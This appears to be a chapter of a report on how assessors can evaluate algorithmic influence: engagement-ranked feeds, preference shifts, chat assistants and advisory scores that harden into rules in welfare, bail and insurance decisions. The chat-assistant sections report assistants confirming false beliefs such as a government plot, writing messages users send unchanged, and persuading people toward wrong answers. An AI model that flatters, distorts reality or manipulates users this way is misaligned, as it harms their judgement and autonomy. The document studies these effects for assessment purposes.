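An assessor can test a benefits officer's reliance on a fraud flag because each claim has a correct outcome. There is usually no correct outcome to check when people make choices about their own lives, such as which video to watch or, with a chat assistant's advice, whether to end a relationship. The system may also change what they want over time. An assessor therefore has to compare what people do with what they say they value, and with what they would have done under a different system.

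### How a recommender works

To build a feed, a social media platform first predicts how a user will respond to each available post. In April 2023, for example, Twitter predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a post (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The platform then ranks the posts by a score based on these predictions. Finally, it records what the user does and uses that to make its next predictions.

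Suppose a platform counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A friend's photo of her tomatoes has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. A post insulting the user's political party has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.65 and is shown first, even if most replies will be complaints. If the user replies to complain, the platform has new evidence that she replies to insulting posts.

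Clicks also depend on where the platform puts a post. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affected likes and reposts. A platform that doesn't correct for this may conclude that people like whatever it already shows them first.

Ranking by engagement can therefore pull people away from what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds young adults had arranged for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. Their feeds had less in common with the engagement feed than a randomly ordered feed did. But what people say isn't necessarily a better guide than what they click. Someone may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable and then never read it.

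### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in a mixed order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's selection differed from the ten newest tweets.

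| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

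Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement serves people badly in general. The algorithm did worse on politics, where it chose angrier tweets that users wanted less. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so the company could have concluded that these users were satisfied.

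Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's tweets so that the ones the user had asked for came first. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This may be partly because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. In the news study, the feeds that young adults arranged for themselves contained about as much content from the other side as the engagement feed did.

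### Field experiments on ranking

The audit covered a single moment, so it can't show whether a feed changes people over time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) with 1,256 US users. A browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University reports changes of about two degrees in the version that *Science* published in 2025.

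These changes are small, but 74% of the participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. This is good evidence that the order of a feed can influence people without their knowing, though it isn't evidence that X's own ranking does so, because the researchers chose what to move.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

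Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, an assessor who turns off a recommender and sees no change can't conclude that it never had an effect. The difference may also have arisen because the participants who had been using the chronological feed were unusual to begin with. They made up only 24% of the participants, and the algorithmic feed was X's default.

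The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts and credible news. On average, they narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

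The effect on time spent was small enough to weaken the argument that a platform can't afford to rank differently. But users also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news didn't improve. Even when researchers consider a feed healthier, someone other than the user is still deciding what the user should see.

### Hypernudges

A nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, contrasts a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, with Google Maps. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, calculates a new one from her position and the current traffic.

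Yeung calls this second kind of influence a hypernudge. The system adjusts a person's options as her behaviour changes, sends data about her back to the designer, and adjusts the options again based on trends among all users. A single change can affect millions of people at once. Yeung argues that these techniques can bypass people's reasoning and that asking for their consent doesn't solve the problem.

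The Google Maps example also shows that a system can adjust constantly without interfering. The driver has chosen where to go and will know whether she gets there. The user of a feed sets no destination, so the platform adjusts the feed toward its own goal. An assessor should find out what that goal is and follow the same users over several weeks, because a single screenshot reveals little about a feed that keeps changing.

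### Estimating changes in preference before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change what people want. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, *u·x*. The method then works as follows:

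1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate their preferences and predict their next choices.
2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender, adding each predicted choice to their history before predicting the next one.
3. Choose a baseline, such as the users' starting preferences or the preferences they would develop if they saw random items.
4. Value the items they choose under the new recommender twice, once by their new preferences and once by the baseline, and add up the differences:

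distance = Σ (*u*<sub>new</sub>·*x* − *u*<sub>baseline</sub>·*x*)

For example, a user's new tastes might lead her to choose political videos that she now values at 8 points. If she would have valued the same videos at only 3 after being shown random items, the difference is 5. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, since there would also be a large difference for someone who had learned to love opera.

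In a simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but the same choices scored −1.09 when judged by the random-item baseline. When the researchers penalised the recommender for moving preferences away from the baselines, its score on the random-item baseline rose to 4.57 and engagement fell to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept voluntarily.

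Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with estimated preferences, which it would have to rely on with real users. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the unpenalised one, estimating its combined score at 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. The method is therefore better for comparing two recommenders than for certifying one as safe. The simulations also don't show how common the problem is, because they deliberately used users whose preferences were worth manipulating.

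### What people hand over to chat assistants

A chat assistant can influence a decision more directly than a feed can, by telling the user what to think or writing the messages she sends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, make a value judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", and also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred.

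| Category | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms that a government plot is targeting the user | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgement to the assistant as a habit | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

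These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant had written them, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

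To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, but regret was one of the signs used to identify those cases, which may partly explain the low ratings.

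These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Using the model to select answers neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of such replies.

The percentages are rough. Claude itself classified the conversations, and the researchers' main check was that over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. By that measure, rating a "severe" case as "moderate" would count as agreement. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since most people who regret taking advice don't tell the assistant.

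### Following an assistant that is wrong

Experiments can measure reliance more precisely by using questions with known answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let them consult an AI assistant. People accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in one of the experiments, people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time when given a small bonus and immediate feedback, up from 20%.

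People seem to need feedback to learn which assistants to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of questions with an assistant. When people saw the right answer after each conversation, a reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart.

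Even feedback had a limited effect. In one experiment, the last question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong all four times before still persuaded 61% of people to switch answers, when about 40% might have switched by chance. The researchers had told the assistant to argue as persuasively as it could, including for false answers, so these figures don't show how often people follow an ordinary assistant's mistakes. They do suggest that users can't be relied on to notice a bad adviser when they never learn the right answer, as when deciding whether to leave a partner.

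An assistant can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions and a model so that the advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the assistant, but only 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the assistant cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

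Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before each question, 8% of those with the assistant declined to answer, compared with 41% of those without it. Film trivia is very different from a medical or financial decision, but an assessor who runs a drill with planted errors can likewise always offer "I don't know" as an answer.

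### Ways to assess such systems

The assessor should compare the system with another ordering. A chronological feed is a convenient comparison because it reflects whom people chose to follow, but it isn't neutral. It favours accounts that post often, and the algorithm may have suggested some of the accounts people follow. An online shop has no chronological order, but it could show some customers equally relevant products in random order. The assessor should assign people to the two orderings at random and include new users where possible, because an experiment limited to existing users may miss changes that have already happened.

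A chat assistant has no obvious neutral version to compare it with. An assessor could compare it with having no assistant, or with a version that asks for the user's own view before giving advice. If people who state their view first reach different decisions from users of the usual design, that design probably influences more than users' knowledge of the facts.

**It helps to ask users later whether they endorse their choices.** Recording what they want beforehand is best, because they may later misremember it to fit what they did. *Compass* (2026), a study of video feeds, measures the share of watched videos, and of viewing time, that matches what people said they wanted to see more of or avoid. If videos a user wanted to avoid are 5% of those she watches but take up 20% of her viewing time, the platform would register strong interest in what she might consider a habit she is trying to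 break.

For a chat assistant, the assessor could contact a sample of consenting users a month after they made a decision with its help. This would reveal regret that Sharma and colleagues could not observe.

**Keep a log of delegated decisions.** For an assistant, the useful entries are:

- what kind of decision it was, and whether it depended on the user's values
- whether the user gave a view before asking for advice
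- whether the assistant replied with a verdict, several options or a question
- how much of a drafted message the user changed before accepting it
- whether the user came back for instructions on the next step

A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet and accepts the answer unchanged has probably lost nothing. An assessor should look more closely if a user does the same with thirty messages to a new partner. Logs of these conversations contain very private material, so the company should give the assessor totals and summaries instead of the conversations themselves. Even a complete log can't show whether the user sent a message or discussed it with a friend first.

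### When approval is a product of the system

Asking people later about a system's influence on them raises the regress problem, because the system may have shaped their answer. For example, most of the users who came to believe in conspiracies with Claude's help expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Asking people beforehand avoids this problem but can rule out changes they would later have good reason to welcome. Someone who used to dislike opera may have good reason to be glad that a recommender changed her mind, and her earlier dislike shouldn't decide whether the change was acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways for an AI system to take account of preferences it can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious.

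An assessor can still learn from users' later answers by giving regret more weight than approval. If a system tends to make people approve of its influence, their approval is weak evidence in its favour. Regret is stronger evidence against the system, because users felt it despite that tendency. The assessor can also check any facts on which a user's approval depends. In a randomised comparison, the assessor can show each group the other group's feed. If both groups prefer whichever feed they are used to, their approval is weak evidence for either feed.

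### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, children and people's mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, undergo an independent audit and publish reports, from which they can remove confidential information.

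The Act doesn't treat interference with a user's judgement as a separate category, so a platform could write a long report on illegal content and barely mention interference. An assessor should look for evidence from ranking experiments, and for outcomes other than time spent and clicks. The Act is well suited to effects like the two-degree change in political feelings, which hardly matters for one person but could matter across an electorate.

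The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which gives assessors a ready-made comparison, and it lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. These provisions apply to a chat assistant only if the European Commission designates it, or a service it is part of, as a very large platform or search engine.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

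Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, whatever the size of the company. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

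The distortion can be the aim of the technique or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm. But most of the influence described in this section would probably not be banned. A feed can make someone angrier without deceiving her, and the harm may be slight. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

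Chat assistants are a harder case. Suppose an assistant repeatedly assures a man that his colleagues are spying on him, and he resigns and loses his income. The harm is significant and the assurance was false, but lawyers could argue over whether flattery learned in training is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". It would also be hard to prove that he would otherwise have stayed. A randomised experiment can show that an assistant makes resignations more common, but not which of the people who resigned would have stayed without it.

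## Finding advisory scores that work as rules

Officials can be legally free to ignore a score and still follow it in nearly every case. A benefits agency might describe its fraud score in its manual as "one factor among many" while its officers refuse 97% of the claims that score 70 or more. The cutoff of 70 then works as a rule for claimants, although no minister or parliament adopted it and nobody can look it up.

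A high rate of agreement between officers and the tool doesn't prove that an advisory score works as a rule, because a careful officer will usually agree with a good tool anyway. An assessor has to find out why officers' decisions are so close to the output.

### How policy gets into software

Public bodies usually have to make rules in the open. A US federal agency, for example, normally publishes a draft of a new binding rule and invites comments. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation defeats this process, because programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts can't review the changes.

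Suppose the law lets officers refuse a claim if the claimant has concealed income. Software can't observe concealment, so a programmer has it look for two missing payslips instead, which changes who comes under suspicion. Citron didn't expect human review to solve this problem, because people tend to defer to automated systems.

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a case from Arkansas. In 2016, the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and had an algorithm decide instead. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". The answer was accurate, but any nurse assessing him in person would have known that it didn't mean he needed less care.

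In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how discretion moves to system designers when this happens. Officials who dealt with the public used to have ample discretion in some large agencies, but in some fields those officials have vanished, and system analysts and software designers have become the key actors. This explains how designers come to make policy, but not why the officials who remain, and have the right to disagree, so rarely do.

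An agency can also set policy by buying software. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, discuss a tool that a state used in criminal sentencing. The choice of how the tool should account for a defendant's gender is a policy decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the evidence suggested that the state had left that decision to the supplier. Agencies tend to treat such purchases as ordinary contracts, so nobody has to publicly justify the choices built into the product. An assessor who finds a threshold of 70 should ask who chose it, because it may be the supplier's default.

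### A threshold with a default action

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail over the phone, in a few minutes and within a day of the arrest. A court officer tells them about the defendant, including whether a checklist rates the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist didn't change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

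*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. It covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised this rate by 15 percentage points. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and their rate hardly changed.

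If judges had treated the recommendation purely as information, it should have had no effect, because they already had the risk levels. Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame. In the study's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

- **money bail:** the chance that the defendant stays in jail × what that costs the judge
- **release without money:** the chance of a new arrest or missed court date × what that costs the judge

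Suppose, using invented numbers, that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which has a downside of 2 for the judge. The expected downside of money bail is then 1. Release has a 20% chance of going wrong, with a downside of 10 from bad publicity, so its expected downside is 2 and the judge requires money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the downside from bad publicity might be only 4. The expected downside of release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the defendant without having changed their mind about the risk.

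The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Nobody measured blame, and some judges may have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute.

The recommendation also never became a rule in practice. About 90% of all defendants qualified for it, but judges still required money from roughly half of them. Kentucky is evidence that a default can change many decisions, but weaker evidence that it can determine nearly all of them.

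The checklist gave up to 24 points, and the law recommended release for anyone with fewer than 14. That threshold did not follow from the checklist either. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set it at 4. Choosing 14 was a policy decision to release more people, and another legislature could have used the same checklist to release fewer.

Albright's method can also help an assessor find a hidden rule. It compares cases just on either side of the threshold, which should be nearly alike. In Kentucky, defendants who scored just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. But they also had a different risk label and fewer past felony convictions, and the gap was already 6.1 percentage points before the law. The recommendation therefore accounts for about 7.6 percentage points, or 6.2 on a more cautious estimate that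 allows for judges who hadn't previously looked at the risk levels.

In the benefits office, officers might refuse 35% of the claims that score 69 and 85% of those that score 70. The evidence in the two groups of files is very unlikely to differ enough to explain that gap. If the agency ran the tool before launch without showing officers the scores, the assessor can check whether refusals also jumped at 70 then.

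### No time and no reason to depart

Poland's system for sorting unemployed people into three groups came much closer to being a rule. Job centre staff entered a person's answers into a questionnaire, and the software picked the group. Staff changed the result in just under 1% of cases in early figures, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The share was still below 4% in later figures.

Staff followed the software even though, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Besides the heavy workloads and fear of scrutiny already mentioned, one reason was that staff had to justify changing the software's result but not accepting it.

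The figures may still overstate how often staff deferred to the computer. Some caseworkers got the group they wanted by choosing different answers in the questionnaire, so no override was recorded. They often had room to do this because they had to fit a person's account of their main obstacle to work into one of 22 options. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was only part of a wider assessment. To detect such changes to answers, an assessor should check how often staff edit their entries after seeing a result, and whether scores cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold.

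The policy behind the groups was hard to see as well. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the labour ministry had adjusted the scoring formula so that about 60% of people in its pilot data would fall into the middle group, which got most of the help, and 20% into each of the other two. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The formula was designed to divide up a budget, which conflicted with a caseworker's efforts to study one person's needs.

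This complicates the account by Bovens and Zouridis, because ministry officials made the most important choice and the software carried it out. The ministry couldn't give orders to local job centres, which had been independent of it since 2000, but it controlled the program they used. An assessor should ask who instructed the designers as well as who wrote the code.

Outsiders needed years to challenge the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules only after going to court. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified by statute which personal data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling was about procedure, so it didn't settle whether an advisory score had become binding in practice.

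### A target for agreement

Managers can turn advice into a rule more directly by requiring staff to stay close to it. This is a central allegation in a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over its use of the tool nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

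Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of UnitedHealth, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that, according to internal documents, staff at the subsidiary that built the tool for predicting patients' stays had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Those who missed the target risked discipline.

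For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for a doctor's opinion. If it applied to an average, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. That could be accurate, but a guide that staff must match this closely works as a rule.

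Such a target also makes the tool look accurate. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 25, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. The patient goes home, so the recorded stay matches the prediction. If the company then trains the next version on these records, that version will learn to predict 17 days for such patients.

The best-known figure in the case is the complaint's allegation that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower than 90%. Still, a company that loses most of its appeals has good reason to check the denials that nobody contested.

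The court has not yet ruled on whether these allegations are true. In February 2025, the judge let the case proceed on the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over information about how it built the tool and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. By autumn 2026, the two sides were preparing to argue over whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

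### Where officials kept departing

Other officials have kept using their own judgement. Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky law before Albright did, found that its effect on bail faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002, and its judges have often departed from them too. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations that came with the scores. Both states had hoped the tools would reduce the number of people in jail or prison.

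De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that child maltreatment hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also resisted risk scores that were wrong because of a technical fault.

| Who decided | What it took to depart | What departing risked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges | A few spoken words | Little, because nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have offended | Departed in about half of eligible cases |
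| Polish job centre staff | Time and a justification | Trouble with a supervisor | Departed in 1% to 4% of cases |
| Staff using nH Predict, as alleged | Missing a target | Discipline | Unknown |
| Allegheny hotline staff | Sometimes a supervisor's approval | Blame if a child they had screened out came to harm | Followed wrong scores less often |

The effort of overriding a result can't explain these differences by itself, since the Allegheny staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to do it. They had heard the call themselves and knew that a mistake could hurt a child. Polish caseworkers also had their own information from interviewing the person. But an override meant extra work and possible trouble for them, while nobody was likely to blame them for accepting a result that turned out badly.

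An official's position probably also affects whether a score works as a rule. Kentucky's judges are elected, and no manager reviews each of their decisions. The law also called for them to take a risk they had previously avoided. A score that recommends refusing people may become a rule more easily than one that recommends leniency, because refusing already feels safe to cautious officials.

This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the cases come from different countries and kinds of work. It suggests asking, in any office, what happens to an officer who follows an output that proves wrong and what happens to one who ignores an output that proves right. If nobody questions the first officer but the second has to explain herself to a manager, the score is likely to become a rule even if it is officially advisory.

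### The argument for binding scores

Officials who depart from a score don't necessarily decide better or more fairly. Before Kentucky introduced its recommendation, 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants avoided money bail, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 9.3 points. Albright calculates that the gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time.

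Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. Two people with identical scores could therefore get different bail because they were arrested in different counties. A binding rule would have prevented that. It would also have spared many more people of both races from money bail, because nine in ten defendants qualified for release.

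Evidence for binding scores also comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites a study by Kleinberg and others which estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. The estimate comes from a simulation, and no court has tried the policy, but the possible benefit is large. People who defend discretion should have to show that it helps the people it is meant to protect, because in Kentucky it often didn't.

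A binding score also causes problems that discretion can limit. Its mistakes apply to everyone, as in the case of the amputee in Arkansas. It also preserves any unfairness in its inputs. In Kentucky, the remaining 3.3-point gap came from differences in things like past convictions and missed court dates. Consistency also helps only if the threshold is a good one. If Kentucky had set the limit at 2 points and made it binding, judges would have consistently demanded money from most defendants. Robodebt and an aged-care assessment tool in Australia both removed human judgement, and they show how much then depends on the rule itself.

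If an agency is convinced by the argument for consistency, it should openly adopt the score as a rule. It should publish the threshold and the reasons for it, invite comments before the rule takes effect, and have someone with political responsibility approve it. It should also say who can grant exceptions and on what grounds, tell people when the rule has decided their case, and set a date to review the rule. In Europe, it would have to accept that the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions may apply. An agency that isn't willing to do this shouldn't use an "advisory" score to get the same result.

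Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, gives a further reason for openness. Managers can correct administrative errors, such as poor data. But an officer who reviews one claim at a time can't fix a political error, such as a failure to decide how much fairness should count against efficiency. *Procurement as Policy* recommends "contestable design", meaning software that exposes the settings involving value judgements and lets people keep revising them.

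Agencies often object that people will cheat if they know the rule. Poland's labour ministry kept its formula secret for this reason, and AlgorithmWatch reports that some unemployed people gamed the questions after Panoptykon published them. This risk justifies some secrecy, but less than agencies usually claim. A benefits agency can announce that officers will refuse claims scoring 70 or more unless an exception applies, and publish how often the score is wrong, without listing every sign of fraud it looks for.

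### Signs of a de facto rule

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an assessor should look for several that support the same conclusion and then check them against the decisions.

In manuals and guidance:

- The manual calls the output advisory but sets out what to do at each score.
- Staff must give reasons for departing from the output and none for following it.
- The guidance contains no example of a case in which departing was right.
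- There is a standard letter for refusing a flagged claim, and officers have to write their own to approve one.

On software screens:

- The recommended decision is already filled in when the officer opens the case.
- An option that the law allows is missing from the menu. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that a court reviewing the decision would have no reason to ask why nobody considered it.
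- Staff can accept many outputs at once. A complaint against another American insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.
- Decisions change sharply at a threshold although the cases on either side are nearly alike.

In budgets and contracts:

- The agency has already counted savings that it can make only if staff follow the output.
- Planners have fixed in advance what share of people will fall into each category.
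- The budget doesn't cover real checks. If 10,000 flagged claims a year each need half an hour, that is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time officers. With one officer, the agency has planned to leave two thirds of them unchecked.
- The threshold is the supplier's default, and nobody at the agency can say who approved it.

In staff targets:

- Managers measure how closely staff match the output, perhaps under a name such as "consistency" or "variance".
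- Supervisors review the cases in which staff departed from the output and never a sample of those in which they followed it.
- Speed targets allow less time per case than a proper check takes.
- Appraisals record an officer's overrides that turned out badly but not the wrong outputs she accepted.

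## Two Australian systems that removed human judgement

Polish job centre staff could change the computer's result but rarely did. Two Australian systems gave staff much less choice. Robodebt calculated debts for welfare recipients between 2015 and 2020, often without an official examining the case. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set older people's home-care funding since November 2025, using answers from a trained assessor who can't change the result.

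Measuring reliance wouldn't reveal much about either system, because a low override rate means nothing when staff aren't allowed to override. An assessor has to find out whether the rule is right, and who can correct the result when the rule doesn't fit a person's circumstances.

### How Robodebt turned yearly income into debts

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits each fortnight based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had yearly earnings figures from employers. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes how the government combined the two. The department that ran Centrelink sent the tax office a file of people who had received payments, and the tax office matched them with its earnings records and sent the file back. An automated system then averaged each person's yearly income across fortnights and compared the result with their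 fortnightly payments.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test), the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,600, even though she correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits.

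Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, because they claim when their work stops or their hours vary. Anyone who worked through an example like this could have predicted the errors before launch.

### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer looked at the file and could ask the employer for pay records. The department did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Robodebt removed the officer's review and the enquiry to the employer from most cases, and by late 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 reviews a week.

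Robodebt sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online. To avoid having their income averaged, they had to supply fortnightly figures, sometimes from payslips that were several years old. If they didn't reply, the system used the average. By law, the government had to establish that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to prove that it didn't.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that averaged income wasn't enough to establish a debt. It scrapped the scheme in May 2020. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunding the money, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in that settlement and another A$475 million in 2025. The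 Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the automation "extremely rigid" because the system could only follow its coded rules until someone changed them.

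Having a human in the loop would not have been enough by itself to prevent the false debts, although a lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer told to treat averaged income as proof would have raised the same debts, though more slowly. The earlier officers were useful because they could get evidence that the tax data didn't contain, much as the child maltreatment hotline staff could correct a faulty score from what they had heard on the call.

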